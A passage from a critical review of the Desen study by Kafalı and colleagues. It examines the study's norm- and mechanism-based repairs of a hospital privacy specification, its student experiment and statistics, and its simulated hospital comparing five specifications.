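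| 2 | Limitation: prohibit outside physicians from disclosing PHI to third parties | Limitation: add the same prohibition |
| 3 | Revoke: authorize confidential requests only outside an emergency | Blocker: let a confidential request override consent only outside an emergency |

The norm-based repair makes sense as policy, but the formal model does not support every step. Step two is meant to fix R-Disclose, which the authors say fails after step one because outside physicians may pass on what they learn. But the fact `share_PHI_thirdparty` does not identify who shares. Under the model's assumption that staff physicians obey their own prohibition, the fact is already false whenever consent is missing, so a strict check would find no failure. The analyst should use separate facts for disclosure by staff and by outsiders.

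Step three does not prevent confidential requests either. An authorization forbids nothing, so a patient who loses it can still make the request. The requirement seems misdirected, since an emergency waiver such as the one HHS issued for Texas in 2025 does not stop patients from asking. The physician's commitment to comply matters instead, and the initial specification already limits it to times without an emergency.

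The mechanism-based repair has a more serious fault. Its software blocks sharing with the family whenever consent is missing. The model also assumes that consent is always missing in an emergency, so the software stops physicians from doing what R-Share says they must be able to do. The analyst could correct this by splitting the mechanism in two:

`m(¬consent, {}, {share_PHI_thirdparty})`

`m(¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, {}, {share_PHI_outside_physician, share_PHI_family})`

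The Blocker step does not repair R-Communication. It changes when a confidential request overrides the patient's consent, but not whether the request persists. Despite the pattern's name, it also loosens a control here, because the mechanism now removes consent in fewer situations.

The article's diagram of the repair hides these faults by merging the two solutions. In one step it adds both the three narrower prohibitions and the software block, then marks R-Share as met. The diagram's last box still includes the block, but the finished specification printed elsewhere in the article does not. That specification combines all three norm-based steps with the Blocker step, so neither repair alone produces it.

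The authors choose between the repairs using their rules of thumb about cost and risk, rating the norm-based repair as cheaper but riskier than the mechanism-based one. They base these ratings on the type of control, without any estimate for this hospital.

The safety rating is doubtful. Mechanize removes the only prohibition on disclosure by staff physicians, and the paper's example of a replacement is a plugin that stops them from downloading or copying what is on their screens. The plugin would not stop a physician from telling a journalist about a patient, and doing so would break no norm. The hospital should keep the prohibition alongside the software.

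Desen also suggests preferring the repair with the fewest patterns, but both repairs use three. It mentions measuring how far a repair departs from the original specification, but does not define that distance.

An automated search would have many more candidates to check. In the article's example, a program applies Grant to an authorization with two conditions in its antecedent. The program may drop either condition, add an alternative to them, or add something to what the authorization permits. With 12 named facts in the specification, there are 20 possible changes to one authorization and roughly 8,000 sequences of three changes. The model checker has to run after every change. Kafalı and colleagues propose limiting the search to facts that bear on the failed requirement, which would considerably reduce the number of candidates.

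## Tests with student modelers and a simulated hospital

Kafalı and colleagues tested Desen in two linked experiments. In the first, graduate students repaired faulty specifications by hand, and half of them had a guide to the patterns. For the second, the researchers merged some of the students' answers into two specifications and ran these in a simulated hospital, alongside three specifications of their own.

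### What the students did

The authors selected 32 computer science graduate students from 68 responses to a recruitment survey and paid each of them $20. They divided the students into two groups with similar industry experience and familiarity with conceptual modeling. Both groups received a tutorial on norms that included a basic explanation of how to refine them, and one group also received the guide to the patterns.

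The students worked on paper in three phases, with a new scenario in each. They wrote down the requirements in ordinary language and then repaired a draft specification. In the first scenario, physicians must not publish PHI online, but they may consult a colleague, and in an emergency they may inform the family. The students received this draft:

`p(physician, hospital, true, publish_phi_online ∨ share_phi_colleague)`

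`a(physician, hospital, true, share_phi_family)`

The draft wrongly forbids consulting a colleague and lets physicians inform the family at any time. The other two scenarios covered passwords and public computers in a hospital, and access to exams, printers and servers in a university department.

Kafalı and Ajmeri wrote a model answer for each scenario and marked the students' answers against it. Coverage is the share of the model answer's norms that a student wrote. Correctness is the share of a student's norms that appear in the model answer. This marking penalizes a student who meets the requirements in a way they did not think of. A model checker could have tested the students' answers directly against the requirements, but the article reports no such check.

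The guide covered only five patterns, all of them for norms and similar in kind to patterns already in Revani. It left out Normify and Mechanize, so the study did not test the patterns the authors call unique to Desen.

The guide also contains part of an answer. Its example of the Limitation pattern adds `p(physician, hospital, true, publish_PHI_online)`, the same prohibition that the first scenario calls for. The tutorial that both groups read has only a more general example, a prohibition on disclosing PHI. The group with the guide could therefore have scored higher by copying an example without using the patterns.

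### Small gains overall, larger ones among beginners

The table gives the average for students with the patterns, then for those without them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the patterns had no effect. The authors count a result as significant when p is below 0.05.

| | All students | New to norms | No industry experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 65% vs. 62% (p = 0.66) | 75% vs. 61% (p = 0.15) | 76% vs. 56% (p = 0.09) |
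| Correctness | 67% vs. 62% (p = 0.55) | 78% vs. 58% (p = 0.03) | 79% vs. 57% (p = 0.048) |
| Total time | 63 vs. 58 minutes | 67 vs. 62 minutes | 66 vs. 48 minutes |

Across all students, the patterns made no significant difference to coverage, correctness or total time. When discussing coverage and correctness, Kafalı and colleagues claim significant gains for beginners, but their figures support this only for correctness.

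The article does not give the number of beginners, but its averages allow an estimate. If students recorded their times in whole minutes, an average of 18.83 minutes fits a group of six, and averages such as 11.60 and 18.40 fit a group of five. These sizes are consistent with the survey data, in which 40% of the students (12 of 30) were new to norms and a third (10 of 30) had worked in industry for less than three months. The percentages fit 30 students, not 32, so two seem to be missing from the survey data. The comparisons among beginners therefore probably involved six people against six and five against five.

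These numbers let us estimate how the other students did. Among the ten students in each group who already knew something about norms, correctness was about 60% with the patterns and 64% without. Among those with industry experience, it was about 62% and 64%. The estimates rely on rounded figures, and such small gaps could easily be chance. But within the group that had the patterns, students new to norms scored 78%, compared with about 60% for those who already knew about norms. It is hard to see why prior knowledge would hurt that much, so luck probably contributed to the beginners' high scores.

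The two correctness results are also significant only if no correction is made for multiple tests. The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that one will come out significant by chance, so they commonly use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Correcting for just the two groups of beginners would lower the cutoff to 0.025, and neither result would pass. The authors applied this correction in their simulation but not in the student study. Dieste and Juristo (2021), in *Publication Bias*, recall finding the same omission in many experiments from a leading software engineering conference.

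Effects that reach significance in small groups also tend to be inflated. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) explains that results vary so much in small samples that only exaggerated estimates pass the cutoff. Kafalı and colleagues report that the average correctness of beginners with and without the patterns differed by about 1.7 standard deviations. A larger study would probably find a smaller difference and might find none.

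Students without industry experience also spent longer on the first phase when they had the pattern guide, taking 35 minutes against 18 without it. At least part of the extra time went into learning the patterns, but it also gave them more practice with norms, which could have improved their answers. According to the paper, students new to norms became faster in the later phases. They finished each one about three minutes sooner than the control group, but students without industry experience did not.

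The students rated the helpfulness of the patterns at 4.4 out of 5. Ratings of difficulty hardly differed between the groups. The article defines the difficulty scale in opposite directions in two places, but this matters little because both groups' averages for learning and using the approach are close to the middle.

### Students in place of practitioners

Kafalı and colleagues call their participants "acceptable surrogates for software engineers" because writing specifications is a practitioner's task and many of the students had worked in industry (about 43% of all the students had done so for more than a year). However, the gains appeared among the students least like practitioners, those with little or no industry experience.

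Other research gives some support for testing with students. Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, review studies in which students and professionals performed about equally well with a technology new to both. Norms would be new to many software engineers too. In the paper's own experiment, 62 students fixed an average of 55% of the bugs in a Java program, and 42 professionals fixed 28%. But the students had trained for the task, while the experimenters interrupted the professionals three times, so the result doesn't show that students are better.

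Similar average performance would not show whether the patterns help practitioners. In *The Price of Using Students*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) warn that a method can help people at one skill level and hurt those at another. They cite an experiment in which software design patterns, reusable solutions to common programming problems, mostly hurt students and mostly helped the most experienced professionals. In the estimates for Desen, by contrast, beginners gained and others lost slightly. Only a test with practitioners could show how the patterns affect them. Such tests are rare. Of the 1,752 participants Sjøberg and Bergersen counted in recent experiments in three journals, including the one that published Desen, only 8% were professionals.

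The researchers tried to limit threats to the study's internal validity by balancing the groups by experience, having students report times and difficulty right after each phase, and giving both groups the same tutorial. The groups were still not comparable, because one had extra reading and worked examples. A fairer control group would have received a guide of equal length with examples but no patterns.

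### The simulated hospital

The simulation has 100 residents and one hospital. At each step, residents fall ill with a set probability, and their health declines until a physician treats them. A physician can treat one critical patient over three steps or three noncritical patients in one step. During an outbreak, every new illness is critical. When the community's average health falls below 75 out of 100, an emergency begins and the hospital calls in outside physicians. They leave when the average rises above 85.

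Kafalı and colleagues compared five specifications:

| Specification | Publishing PHI online | Sharing PHI with other physicians | Informing the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Prohibition | Prohibition outside emergencies | Authorization in emergencies |
| Mech | Software block | Software allows it in emergencies | Software allows it in emergencies |
| Stos | Software block | Prohibition outside emergencies | Authorization in emergencies |
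| Desen | Prohibition | Authorization at all times | Authorization at all times, prohibition outside emergencies, commitment in emergencies |
| Control | Prohibition | Authorization at all times | Authorization in emergencies, prohibition outside them |

The authors wrote Norm, Mech and Stos (short for "sociotechnical optimization") themselves. They built the Desen specification from the answers of students who had the patterns, and Control from the answers of students who did not.

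Each specification ran three times in each of eight settings, for 10,000 steps per run. The settings combine few or many physicians, low or high rates of illness and outbreaks, and low or high compliance by outside physicians. Staff physicians follow their norms 90% of the time, and outside physicians 70% or 90%. The settings for Mech instead vary how often the software works, again between 70% and 90%.

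These are the averages across the eight settings:

| | Norm | Mech | Stos | Desen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized disclosures | 0.97 | None | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Residents alive, out of 100 | 56.91 | 34.48 | 59.15 | 61.71 | 57.63 |
| Average community health, 0–100 | 44.97 | 28.11 | 46.65 | 48.75 | 45.55 |

The Desen specification had the highest averages for survival and health. The specifications differed significantly on all three measures in an overall test, but no two differed significantly in survival or health in the follow-up tests. Stos had significantly fewer disclosures than Norm and Control. Its advantage over the Desen specification was nearly as large but not significant.

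The reported statistics seem to come from an analysis that used eight averages per specification, one for each setting, and ignored that all the specifications ran in the same settings. Survival varied so much between settings that this analysis could miss a real difference between specifications. A paired t-test avoids this problem by comparing the Desen and Control specifications setting by setting, but on the published survival figures it still gives a p-value of about 0.21.

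Mech did worst on survival because, according to the authors, critically ill patients could not get treatment when the software failed. This result follows largely from the assumption that software fails 10% or 30% of the time. The simulation gives outside physicians the same failure rates, which conflicts with the authors' rule of thumb that a malfunction is less of a risk than a norm violation. A hospital with such unreliable software would presumably keep a manual fallback.

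Stos avoids the problem because its only software blocks online publication and does not affect treatment. The authors attribute the low number of disclosures to this block. But the simulation settings vary software failures only for Mech, and the article gives no failure rate for the block in Stos. The simulation therefore supports using software where a failure would not harm patients, but it does not establish how large the privacy gain is.

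### Where the Desen specification's lead comes from

The two student specifications do not represent the two groups of students. Kafalı and colleagues first discarded answers with too many errors, which left nine from the group with the patterns and five from the control group. The difference favors the patterns, but with 16 students per group it could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.29). The researchers then discarded five of the nine good answers because those students had not used any patterns, and two answers from the control group that contained redundant norms.

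That left four answers with patterns and three without, and the authors merged them by different rules. Control contains the solution on which all three students agreed. The Desen specification is the "most general solution" plus a commitment that appeared in at least two answers:

`c(physician, hospital, emergency, share_PHI_family)`

The authors attribute the better survival under the specification to this commitment. It makes physicians contact the family in an emergency, whereas under Control they wait for the family to ask, which has a 50% chance of happening. In the simulation, a critical patient whose family knows of the illness has a 25% chance of recovering in two steps instead of three. The authors thus built the benefit of informing families into the model and cite no medical evidence for its size.

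Even so, the built-in benefit is modest. If each family has one chance to ask and physicians always comply, the commitment shortens the average treatment of a critical patient from 2.875 steps to 2.75, or by about 4%. Such savings could add up in an overloaded hospital, but the results by setting do not look like the effect of a small, steady advantage.

The Desen specification's lead over Control in survival comes entirely from the two settings that combine frequent illness with low compliance by outside physicians. With few physicians, 67 residents survived under the Desen specification and 45 under Control; with many physicians, 93 and 82 survived. The Desen specification also had more disclosures than Control in both of these settings. In the other six settings, survival was nearly equal, averaging 55.6 residents under the Desen specification and 55.7 under Control.

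When illness was frequent, survival under the Desen specification rose as outside physicians became less compliant, from 56 to 67 with few physicians and from 86 to 93 with many. This is unexpected, because less reliable physicians inform fewer families, which should weaken the commitment. Each setting was run only three times, so random variation may account for much of the increase.

Another result raises doubts about the simulation. Under every specification except Mech, more residents survived in the settings with more illness and outbreaks. Under Norm, for example, survival with few physicians and high compliance was 36 when illness was rare and 61 when it was frequent. This may be because outbreaks bring in outside physicians sooner, but the article does not discuss the result.

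The appendix tables that list survival and health by setting also appear to have swapped captions. The averages in the table labeled as survival match the health figures in the main results, and vice versa. The figures above follow the main results, which agree with the article's box plots. If the main results are right, average health was below 75 in every setting, so the hospital probably spent much of its time in an emergency and the simulation would have tested the rules for ordinary conditions very little.

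This may have reduced the effect of a contradiction in the Desen specification. As printed, the specification authorizes physicians to inform the family at all times but prohibits them from doing so outside emergencies. The article labels the authorization as a result of the Revoke pattern, which should have narrowed it, but the authorization is identical to the one in the initial draft. The authors probably meant to restrict it to emergencies, as in Control.

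Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may not be realistic, and say that using eight of them partly addresses this. They also list three simplifications: physicians are equally compliant, residents are equally prone to illness, and there are only two types of illness, with fixed treatment times. They defend these by saying that they want to compare specifications, not model real healthcare. But a comparison can also depend on such assumptions. All eight settings use the same 25% chance of early recovery, so the results cannot show how much the Desen specification's lead depends on it. Rerunning the simulation with that chance set to zero would show whether any of the lead remains.
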